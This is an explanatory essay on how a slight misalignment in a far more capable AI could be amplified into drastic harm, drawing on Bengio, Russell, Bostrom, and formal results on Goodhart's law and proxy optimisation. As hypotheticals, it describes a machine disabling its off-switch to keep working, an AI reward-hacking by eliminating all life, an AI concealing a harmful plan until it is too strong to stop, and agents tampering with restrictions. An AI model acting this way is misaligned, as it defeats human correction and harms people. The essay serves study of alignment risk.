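# Power Asymmetry Between Humans and More Intelligent AI: How Small Misalignments Could Cause Drastic Harm

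## The argument and the terms it uses

Engineers usually build an AI system by giving it an objective, such as a score to maximize, and letting it work out how to achieve that objective. They can rarely specify exactly what they want, so the objective is nearly always an approximation. In a weak system, the mismatch is a nuisance. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI from doing serious harm, have long argued that the same mismatch could be disastrous in a system far more intelligent than its makers, because the system would pursue the wrong objective very effectively and nobody could stop it.

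Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, made this argument in his 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, written as a dialogue with a sceptic. The sceptic's ninth objection is that engineers need only give an AI a reward function (a formula that scores its behaviour) that specifies what people want. Bengio answered that this is very difficult, perhaps impossible to do anywhere near perfectly, and that even a slight misalignment would probably end up "amplified by the difference in power or intelligence" between people and the AI. Differences among people do not generally have such drastic results, he argued, because most people have comparable intellects and many weaker people can join together, as they do in a democracy, to balance someone more powerful. He compared the differences between an AI's goals and people's goals to those between people's goals and the goals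 of species they have driven extinct.

The parts of this argument are older than the FAQ. Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Turing was worried about superior intelligence itself. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), added the worry about mistaken objectives. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, discussed checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after ten to twenty hours of play, and warned that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interfere with had better be sure of "the purpose put into the machine". A machine that learned war from a war game with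 badly chosen rules, Wiener wrote, might win on points at the cost of national survival. Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, took up a 1965 suggestion by the mathematician I. J. Good that a machine better than people at designing machines could set off an "intelligence explosion", which is a reason to expect a wide gap between machine and human intelligence. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, named two parts of the worry. The King Midas problem is that people may give a machine an objective they do not really want, as Midas did when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. The gorilla problem is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. Bengio's short version combines these problems and adds a contrast with the way people hold one another in check.

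### Objectives and misalignment

The *true objective* is what the people who build or use an AI actually want, whether or not they can state it. The *proxy objective* is the imperfect substitute that the AI pursues. Russell illustrates the difference with a self-driving car whose passenger asks to reach the airport as fast as possible. A car that took this literally would drive at 180 miles per hour. If the passenger adds that it must keep to the speed limit, it will accelerate and brake as hard as it can and swerve through traffic to stay at the limit, and perhaps push other cars aside to gain a few seconds at the terminal. The passenger would have to add many more conditions before the proxy came close to the true objective, which was for the car to drive roughly like a skilled person in a bit of a hurry.

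*Misalignment* is any difference between the objective an AI pursues and the true objective. It can arise even when the designers write the objective down correctly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a video-game agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was usually at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the end of the level anyway. The designers had specified the right goal, but the agent had learned a different one that happened to fit the training. Bengio and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, and use *goal misspecification* for cases where the stated objective is itself wrong.

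Other writers use the word misalignment for anything from small faults to very large ones. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by ASIS International, applies the term to AI systems whose goals conflict with what developers, users or society at large intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes a spectrum whose far end is a durable objective incompatible with human safety. A model that exploits a loophole or conceals information to advance its objective falls some way short of that. Bengio's argument requires only a slight misalignment and does not require the AI to bear people ill will.

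*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone makes the measure the target. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, for example, Bengio treats seeking pleasure and avoiding pain as evolution's proxies for survival and reproduction. These proxies work fairly well until an animal finds a way to get the pleasure directly, as in drug addiction.

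*Reward hacking* is scoring well on a proxy objective in a way that defeats its purpose. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, an AI whose goal is to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases could get a perfect score by eliminating all life. Corporations do something similar when their lawyers find a legal way to avoid a tax that the legislature meant them to pay.

An *instrumental goal* is something an agent seeks because it helps with other goals. Money and staying in operation are examples. Russell imagines a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. Even without a built-in survival instinct, if the machine is intelligent enough to see that it will fail if someone switches it off, it has a reason to disable its off-switch, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

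### Capability and power

*Capability* is how well an agent performs tasks such as planning, persuading, inventing and writing software. *Power* is the ability to bring about an outcome even when others resist. An agent can have a great deal of one and little of the other, though everyday speech often treats them as the same thing, as does Bengio's phrase "power or intelligence". Bengio and colleagues mention people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralyzed but whose minds are intact. However intelligent they are, they cannot act on the world. Conversely, an unintelligent heir who commands an army has a great deal of power but little capability.

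Some capabilities give an AI more power than others. Russell notes that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic but cannot take over the world. In the FAQ, Bengio calls an AI "superhuman" if it outperforms people on a vast array of tasks, and "superdangerous" if it is superhuman and would also pose a significant threat to humanity if it had goals that led to catastrophe. The skills that would make an AI superdangerous include strategic reasoning, manipulation, research on new technologies, and hacking. An AI's power also depends on what it can access. An AI on an isolated computer can act only through its conversations with its operators, but one with internet access could do much more. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could now lead an organisation entirely remotely.

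*Optimisation power* is how strongly an agent can push the world towards states that score high on its objective. It is not quite the same as capability, because a system may have skills it never uses to change the world, and it differs from power because there may be no resistance to overcome. Russell describes the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. They aim to maximise clicks, and one way to do that is to change the users so that their tastes become more predictable. The algorithms are not particularly intelligent and cannot resist a company that decides to switch them off, yet they influence billions of people.

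A *superintelligence* is an AI more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The definition includes "nearly" because intelligence consists of many abilities and has no single scale. Russell says chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but this has given them little power in the world. Bengio adds that an AI could become a major threat without surpassing people at everything or being completely general.

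*Collective action* is many agents acting together to achieve a result that none could achieve alone. Examples include a strike and an alliance of small states against a large one.

### The argument in numbered steps

In these terms Bengio's few sentences come to six premises and a conclusion.

1. An AI's proxy objective will differ, at least slightly, from the true objective of the people who build or use it.
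2. The more optimisation power an AI has, the more harm a given misalignment can do.
3. An AI far more capable than people could gain far more power than people have.
4. Differences between people's objectives seldom end in catastrophe, because people are close enough in capability for many weaker ones to check a stronger one by collective action.
5. People could not check a far more capable AI in this way.
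6. When people, a far more capable species, had goals that conflicted with the needs of other species, they often drove those species extinct, frequently without meaning to.

Conclusion: a far more capable AI whose objective is only slightly wrong could do drastic harm to people, up to and including their extinction.

Bengio states some of these premises outright and leaves others to the reader. In the FAQ, he explains that the objective in premise 1 is imperfect because people do not agree on what they want or on how to formalise it. The step from capability to power in premise 3 is implied only by the "or" in "power or intelligence". Bengio explains what protects people from one another, but leaves the reader to infer premise 5, that a much more capable AI would fall outside that protection. The extinctions in premise 6 are a comparison. The reasoning from premises 1 to 5 does not depend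 on them, but they are its only actual cases in which a large gap in capability went badly for the weaker side.

The conclusion is about what could happen if someone builds such an AI, and carries no probability. Bengio handles likelihood separately in the FAQ, with a poll that asks readers to put a number on each of four statements:

- A: within ten years, without relevant changes in regulation, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford.
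- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if A happens and then B or C, existing defences will protect people.

The approximate risk of catastrophe is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)].

If all four probabilities are one half, the result is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 19 per cent. The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming the two are independent. The six premises don't cover B, malicious use. Premises 1 and 2 are relevant to C, the dangerous misalignment, and premises 3 to 5 are relevant to D, the defences.

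### Two ways a capability gap can amplify an error

Bengio's word "amplified" covers two mechanisms. One is *over-optimisation*. People choose a proxy objective because it matches what they want in the situations they know, so the proxy and the true objective tend to disagree in less familiar situations. A weak optimiser never reaches these. The passenger's careless order to the car, for example, would do little harm in a golf cart. An agent with more optimisation power pushes further towards whatever scores high on the proxy, and so further into situations where the two objectives disagree. Bengio and colleagues are referring to this mechanism when they write that the computing resources an AI has for planning could amplify a small ambiguity in its safety instructions.

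The other mechanism is *loss of correction*. When a machine does something unwanted, people ordinarily notice and stop the damage by switching it off or changing its instructions. A more capable agent can make this harder by being fast, because the operator may have a working off-switch but not know until too late when to use it. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up without a sense of his body's position. Wiener's example is a bottle factory that runs at maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner with unsalable stock before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. The agent may also resist correction, as Russell's coffee machine does by disabling its off-switch, and the outcome then depends on who has more power.

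Over-optimisation and loss of correction can each occur without the other. Suppose a town limits what its factories may release into the river, and inspectors take their samples at noon. A small firm's clever manager notices the hour and releases everything at night. This is over-optimisation, because the river is worse off than it would have been under a less clever manager. But the firm has no influence, so the council changes the rule as soon as somebody sees dead fish. Now suppose instead that the firm is the largest employer in town and its manager has no imagination. It releases what the rules have always allowed, which is somewhat more than the residents want. Whenever they ask for a stricter limit, the firm threatens to leave and the council gives way. This is loss of correction with hardly any optimisation, and the harm grows each year because nobody can end it.

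Bengio sees the two together in real corporations. A more powerful corporation is more likely to discover loopholes, and it can also lobby for laws that suit it. Russell named nearly the same pair in a remark that the Future of Life Institute quotes, attributing the risk from AI to "the unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who set its objectives.

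Premise 2 is about over-optimisation, while loss of correction depends on premises 3 to 5, and the two need different kinds of evidence. If an experiment finds that a stronger model scores better on a proxy while the results people care about get worse, that is evidence of over-optimisation, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have stepped in. The history of revolts and coalitions is relevant to correction and has little to do with how well anyone specified an objective.

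*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical AI that combines the two mechanisms. Its final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by being useful and pleasant and by making money, and the sponsor grows happier as it becomes more capable. Eventually it is intelligent enough to realize that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably. If it has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage by then, any attempt to stop it will fail. If it does not, it may hide the idea until it is too strong for the sponsor or anyone else to resist.

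## How optimising an incomplete objective destroys what it leaves out

Pursuing a proxy objective harder can do damage even when the proxy usually rises and falls with what people want. Suppose a school sets out to raise its test scores. At first the easiest ways to do this also help the pupils, such as explaining things more clearly and setting more homework. Once the school has used these up, it can still raise scores by drilling old exam papers and cutting music and history, and after that by altering the answer sheets. Scores rise throughout, but the pupils' learning rises only at first, then levels off and falls.

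### Goodhart's law and its variants

Goodhart's own version of the law, from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, was that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In the *regressional* variant, selecting for high scores on an imperfect proxy also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average, but not as good as their height suggests. Every inexact measure has this problem, but the result is only disappointing, since the team is still better than one chosen at random. The *extremal* variant is more dangerous. The proxy tracks the goal over the range people have observed, but strong selection pushes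 beyond that range, where the relationship may not hold. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind speed, which depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

In the *causal* variant, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal, like a teacher who changes the grades. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured over-optimisation in language models, gives the subtler example of answer length. Long answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. In the *adversarial* variant, another agent exploits the proxy for its own goals. In a well-known story that may not be true, the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

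The damage depends a great deal on what the errors in the proxy are like. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. They then ask what value of G to expect among the cases in which M exceeds a threshold m. Raising m represents optimising harder. If G and ξ both follow normal distributions and G varies more than ξ, then for large m

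E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of G, b is the variance of ξ and c is their covariance. With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0, each extra point on the proxy still brings two-thirds of a point of the goal, however high the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the *benign* form of the law, because the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the proxy dwindles to nothing among the selected cases. In the *weak* form the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the *strong* form it sinks to its minimum. They found the strong form in a case where the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are not very rare, and where large errors tend to go with low values of the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports a similar result: if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than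 the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

So pursuing a flawed proxy harder is sometimes harmless, and these statistical models give no reason to expect an AI's errors to be the harmful kind. A model that includes limited resources does, because the agent needs resources to raise its score and can take them from whatever its objective leaves out.

### The model and its two theorems

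Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a person who can change the world only through a robot, which stands for any AI agent. The model has five parts:

- A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that people value. Attribute i has a floor bᵢ, below which it cannot fall.
- The true utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute.
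- A cost function C(s) is also continuous and rises with every attribute. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0.
- The proxy utility Ũ depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and rises with each of those.
- The robot moves the world through feasible states until Ũ approaches its highest feasible value. It can take any route.

By Theorem 1, if the state settles at some point s*, then sₖ* = bₖ for every attribute k that the proxy leaves out, meaning that the robot drives every neglected attribute to its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly without reducing its score, then use the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise its score, so it would not have finished optimising.

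This need not be bad. The floor might be quite comfortable, or the gains elsewhere might be worth the sacrifice. Theorem 2 identifies when the outcome must be bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation *u-costly* if true utility ends up at u or lower as the proxy approaches its maximum. They prove that the following two statements are equivalent:

1. For every number u, the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact.
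2. For every number u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on J < L attributes, and every neglected attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.

A set of this kind is compact if it is closed and bounded. Here that means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually either run out of resources or push utility below u. If this holds, full optimisation will reduce utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that one neglected attribute can fall far enough.

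The result depends on each assumption. Raising any attribute takes resources, so a neglected attribute above its floor ties up resources that the robot could use elsewhere. If community well-being took no resources, the robot would have no reason to reduce it. The proxy also always rises with the attributes it includes, so the robot always has a reason to increase them further. A robot whose objective was a fixed amount of revenue might stop with everything else intact. Finally, the robot is assumed to be a powerful enough optimiser to reach the maximum.

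Compactness ensures that trades between attributes eventually become bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell connect it to the *sensitivity* of an attribute, (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), which is roughly how much utility people gain per unit of resources put into attribute i. If U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and C never becomes too flat, compactness holds if each attribute has diminishing returns, meaning that its sensitivity never increases as the attribute grows and tends to zero.

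The robot in this model has no hostile goal and faces no resistance, and the person sets the proxy once and never intervenes. The theorems therefore concern over-optimisation, not the loss of a person's ability to correct the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be avoided if the person can keep updating the proxy or if the robot leaves the neglected attributes unchanged.

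### A recommendation system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that chooses what users see on a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four values. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and space on the page. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and quality in the proxy.

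Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that the system starts with a chronological or random ranking, with high diversity and well-being, but they give no figures. For illustration, suppose it starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with the attributes in the order above, and that none can fall below zero. This uses the whole budget, since 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100. Suppose also that the system raises revenue and quality equally and lets diversity and well-being fall equally.

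| Revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.40, 6.40) | 6 | 18.8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises and then falls because each further gain in revenue requires giving up more diversity. When revenue is at 1 and diversity is at 7, a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by only a seventh as much, which is a worthwhile trade. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the exchange is one for one. By (7, 7, 1, 1) a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by seven times as much, but the proxy doesn't include that loss, so the system keeps making the trade. In the last step of the table, the proxy rises by about 1 per cent and true utility falls by more than a tenth.

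A weak optimiser that stops anywhere between the first row and (7, 7, 1, 1) leaves people better off than they were. If it stops halfway, at a proxy score of 10, it reaches the best state available. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a general result of this kind, called "Goldilocks' law", which says that some proxies let an agent of limited capability improve on the present but would lead a sufficiently capable agent to cause a catastrophe. Testing a proxy on a weak system can therefore miss the danger, because there is no sign of trouble in the first half of the table.

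The initial gain also depends on where the system starts. If the designers had put diversity and well-being in the proxy instead, the system would have taken resources from revenue and quality, which were already scarce, and true utility would have fallen from 16 to 14.1 without rising first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy in their own version, and all of them eventually led to a loss.

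The lower the floors, the more the system can take away and the worse off the users end up. If diversity and well-being could not fall below 3, the system would stop at (6.40, 6.40, 3, 3), with utility 18.8, and the users would be better off than at the start. With a floor of 1, they would end where they began, at 16, and with a floor of 0, they end at 14.1.

A sum-of-squares budget cannot show what happens with floors below zero, because the square of a negative number is positive and would use up budget. The philosopher Sven Neth gives a better example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), which analyses when maximising a proxy does harm. Neth considers two attributes, x and y, with the budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. If the floor of y is 0, x and true utility both end at about 4.25. If the floor is −100, the optimiser takes y all the way down, but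 x rises only to about 4.32, which is the limit on this budget. True utility falls to about −96. The optimiser gives up 100 units of y to gain less than a tenth of a unit of x, and it would give up more y if the floor were lower still.

Social media companies rank posts largely by predicted engagement, and two audits compared the results with what users say they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the platform. But users did not prefer the political tweets it selected, and said those tweets made them feel worse about their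 political opponents.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values that 715 American users professed with the values expressed in their feeds on X (formerly Twitter). Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the ones the algorithm promoted among those posts tended to go against their values, with a correlation of −0.15. In a replication, the latter correlation was slightly positive for Republicans. One possible reason the algorithm promotes posts that go against users' values is that people often reply to posts they object to, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation causally.

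Both audits compare a ranked feed with an unranked one, so they provide the equivalent of only two rows of the table. They are good evidence that engagement and users' stated values diverge in practice, but they cannot show whether a weaker version of the same ranking would have served users better than no ranking.

### Neth's conditions for harm

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for harm, for two reasons. The first is that compactness is too weak to show that optimisation makes things worse. It holds in the example with the budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and floors of zero, but if the world starts at x = y = 2, with utility 4, maximising x raises utility slightly, to 4.25. Theorem 2 implies only that the result would be bad if the floor were low enough, and the floor may not be that low.

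The other reason is that compactness is too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. If no state is worse than −100, then the set of affordable states with utility of at least −100 includes every affordable state. That set extends downwards without limit, so it isn't compact. Someone who thinks that nothing could be worse than the end of all life might well have a utility function like this. Neth also shows that the utilities in the two-attribute example can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. Compactness then no longer holds, but the optimiser does just as much damage as measured by that ranking.

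Neth proposes two conditions in its place. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one neglected attribute above its floor. Fully optimising the proxy puts all the neglected attributes at their floors, so it cannot produce one of these best states. *Actual Balance* is more demanding. It holds if some neglected attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. This condition requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, not exact numbers. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its publication count. The department might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for many more of them, but no number of papers would make up for having no significance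 at all.

Actual Balance guarantees harm, but harm can also occur without it. In the recommendation example, a feed with no diversity could have a utility of 17.3 if the other three attributes were each at 5.77. That is higher than the starting value of 16, so Actual Balance fails for diversity, and it fails for well-being by the same arithmetic. Utility still falls to 14.1 because the system drives both diversity and well-being to zero.

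Neth also distinguishes two measures of the damage. The *ideal proxy loss* is the gap between the best feasible utility and the utility reached when the proxy is highest, which in the example is 20 − 14.1, or 5.9. The *actual proxy loss* is the fall in utility from the starting point to the point where the proxy is highest, which is 1.9. If the designers could discover the true objective and maximise it while losing less than 5.9 in utility, they should do so.

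These conditions seem a better foundation for premise 2 than compactness. The actual world plausibly contains things, such as breathable air, whose complete loss nothing else could make up for. The loss of some other attributes could be made up for, so how much harm an incomplete objective does depends on what it leaves out. Neth's results, like the original theorems, apply only in the long run. They include no estimate of how much optimisation power an AI would need before things got worse.

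### Proxies that include every attribute

A further limitation, which Neth acknowledges, is that a real proxy may depend on every attribute, but in a simplified way. For instance, if true utility is αx + βy and nobody knows the weights α and β, people might use x + y. A reward based on people's overall ratings of an AI's answers is arguably a proxy of this kind, since raters can react to anything they notice. Neither theorem applies to such a proxy, because it neglects no attributes.

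In the recommendation example, suppose that the proxy includes all four attributes but gives revenue and quality twice their proper weight. Even with unlimited optimisation, the system ends at (6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16), with a true utility of 19.0, which is well above the starting value and close to the best possible. If revenue and quality get ten times their proper weight, the system ends at a utility of 15.5, slightly worse than the start. Leaving an attribute out is the extreme case of giving it too little weight.

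The result is so mild partly because each extra unit of an attribute uses up more of the budget than the last. Suppose instead that the four attributes only have to add up to 20, and that people value each one at its square root, so they care less about each extra unit. The best state is (5, 5, 5, 5), with utility 8.9. If the proxy adds up the attributes but gives revenue 1 per cent too much weight, the system puts everything into revenue and ends at (20, 0, 0, 0), with utility 4.5. Half the value is lost because the proxy ignores diminishing returns, even though it includes every attribute and its weights are almost right.

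The objection does weaken the theorem, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result does not extend to every imperfect objective. A crude proxy that includes everything people care about can be safe to maximise, but including everything does not guarantee safety, and later theorems deal directly with such proxies. The objection also does not show that proxies that merely correlate with the goal are safe. Suppose people care only about x but measure y because the two have gone together in the past. The proof of Theorem 1 makes no assumptions about true utility, so a system that maximises y still drives x to its floor.

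In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used small simulated worlds to estimate how often optimising a distorted proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward and blended it with the other to make a series of proxies, so most of the proxies responded to everything that the true reward did. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward reached a peak and then fell as the optimisation became stronger.

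The explanation is geometric. Every way an agent can behave corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, an agent that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction increases both. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and move along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy, but that direction may lower the true reward. Each new face forces another turn that could lower the true reward, so a decline becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

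Karwowski and colleagues also devised a rule for when to stop optimising, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the two directions. The rule prevented every decline in their experiments, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as further optimisation would reduce the reward under any possible true reward function within that limit.

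None of these models is rich enough to show that a misaligned AI would cause human extinction. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, describe what a formal model would need to help settle whether virtually any goal would lead to extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They take no side on that question. The model could not treat the things people care about as basic ingredients, because part of the difficulty is that nobody can define happiness or being alive in physical terms. The agent would have to be able to take apart almost anything in its environment, and some outcome would have to represent extinction. The model would also need to include at least one of the ways a real agent might get around restrictions, such as copying itself or tampering with them.

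Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does not meet these conditions. In their example, community well-being is just a number, and the robot cannot tamper with its budget. The model explains why a stronger optimiser takes more from what its objective neglects, but the modeller chooses how far those neglected things can fall. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model with all the necessary features would be too complicated for anyone to solve, so the danger could be real but "invisible to current scientific methods".

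## How small an error in the objective can still end in catastrophe

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems are about objectives that leave out something people value. Bengio's argument assumes a smaller error, an objective that is only slightly wrong. Whether a slight error is enough for catastrophe depends on how one measures its size, and there are several reasonable ways. An AI might rate nearly every situation as people do but misjudge a few, or it might put a little value on something people want only as a means. Or its designers might have conveyed only part of what they want. Researchers have proved that each of these errors can lead to very bad outcomes under strong optimisation, but their theorems rest on different assumptions and leave much about real systems uncertain.

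### Objectives that are wrong about a few situations

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine researchers who train an AI agent, check that its objective is close enough to human values, and then let it optimise the world. The world can be in any of a set of states X. Human value f gives each state a score, and so does the agent's objective g. Before the agent acts, the states have probabilities p. The agent has optimising power k, a number from zero upwards, and it changes the probabilities to Ωₖ(g, p). Cross and colleagues call Ω an *optimiser* if it has four properties:

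- With k = 0, the probabilities stay at p.
- The expected value of g never falls as k rises.
- As k grows without limit, the probability that g is above any given level short of its maximum approaches 1.
- In the same limit, the expected value of g approaches its maximum.

If the scores are bounded, the last two properties are equivalent.

An objective g is *η-catastrophic* if, as k grows, expected human value ends up at η or lower, whatever the starting probabilities and whichever optimiser the agent uses. It is *catastrophic* if expected human value falls to the lowest score of any state. This definition is demanding because a single optimiser with a better result is enough to show that an objective is not catastrophic. But it is loose about severity, since the worst state in the model counts as a catastrophe even if it is a minor harm such as a late train.

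In the simplest version, there are finitely many states, all scores lie between 0 and 1, and the error is the share of states the agent scores wrongly. The researchers can guarantee that this share is at most β. By Theorem 4.1, if people score some states higher than others but give no state a 1, a catastrophic objective can satisfy this guarantee if and only if β ≥ 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of states.

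The proof has two cases. If β is below 1/|X|, g cannot differ from f at even one state, so g is the same as f and is safe. If β is at least 1/|X|, g can differ from f at the state people like least and score it at 1. Every other state scores less than 1, so a strong enough optimiser will almost certainly bring about the worst one.

Theorem 4.2 describes a case where larger errors are tolerable. Suppose people give at least three different scores and consider m states perfect. A catastrophic objective can then pass if and only if β ≥ (m + 1)/|X|, because the agent has to be wrong about every perfect state as well as a terrible one. If people thought half of all states were perfect, the researchers could tolerate errors on half of all states.

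Part of this extra tolerance comes from the definition of catastrophe. An objective that gives both a perfect state and a terrible state a score of 1 is not catastrophic in the technical sense, because some optimisers would bring about the perfect state, even though others would bring about the terrible one.

### The railway junction

Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People score letting both trains go straight at 0.9, turning only the second at 0.7, turning only the first at 0.4, and turning both, which makes them crash, at 0. The agent agrees about the first three states but scores the crash at 1.0. It is wrong about one state in four, so β = 1/4.

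How likely the crash is depends on k and on the kind of optimiser. One kind is the *Boltzmann optimiser*, which gives each state x the probability

p(x) × e^(k·g(x)) / Σ p(y) × e^(k·g(y)),

where the sum is over all states y. Suppose that the four settings are equally likely to begin with, so that p cancels out. With k = 10, the settings have the weights e⁹ ≈ 8,103, e⁷ ≈ 1,097, e⁴ ≈ 55 and, for the crash, e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026. These add up to 31,281, so the chance of a crash is 22,026/31,281, or about 70 per cent. Expected human value is

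(0.9 × 8,103 + 0.7 × 1,097 + 0.4 × 55 + 0 × 22,026) / 31,281 ≈ 0.26.

The same calculation for other values of k gives the following results. The last column is for an agent with the correct objective.

| k | Chance of a crash | Expected human value | Expected human value with the correct objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.006 | 0.90 |

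With two switches, a mistake about one state covers a quarter of the states, which is not small. But each added switch doubles the number of states, so with 20 switches there are more than a million. By Theorem 4.1, a mistake about just one of them can still be catastrophic.

A rarer error takes more optimisation to find. Suppose that a large junction has a million settings. One is a crash, which the agent again scores at 1.0, and the rest are divided equally between settings worth 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. Choosing a setting at random gives an expected value of about 0.67. The agent achieves an expected value of 0.90 at k = 50, which is almost the best possible, and 0.84 at k = 100, but only 0.08 at k = 150.

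The delay is also short compared with how much rarer the error has become. The agent scores the crash 0.1 higher than the best setting, so the crash becomes the most likely result once e^(0.1k) exceeds the number of settings worth 0.9. Making the crash a thousand times rarer postpones this by only about 69 units of k. Making the error smaller helps more, because if the agent scored the crash at 0.91 instead of 1, the same collapse would take ten times as much optimising power.

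### Checks that sample the world

Most features of the real world vary continuously, so Cross and colleagues also model the world as a point in an n-dimensional cube, which could represent the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Human value, f, and the agent's objective, g, are continuous functions that each reach both 0 and 1. The researchers guarantee that if they draw a state at random, the chance that f and g differ by more than α is below β. By Theorem 5.1, for every f, a catastrophic g can pass this check however small α and β are, provided the state is drawn from a probability density.

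Cross and colleagues construct such an objective by starting with a close copy of f and adding a spike that rises to 1 at the state people like least. They trim the copy's highest scores slightly so that the tip of the spike is the only maximum. They also add a second spike down to 0 elsewhere so that g still uses the whole scale. They can make the spikes thin enough for g to pass the check, however strict it is.

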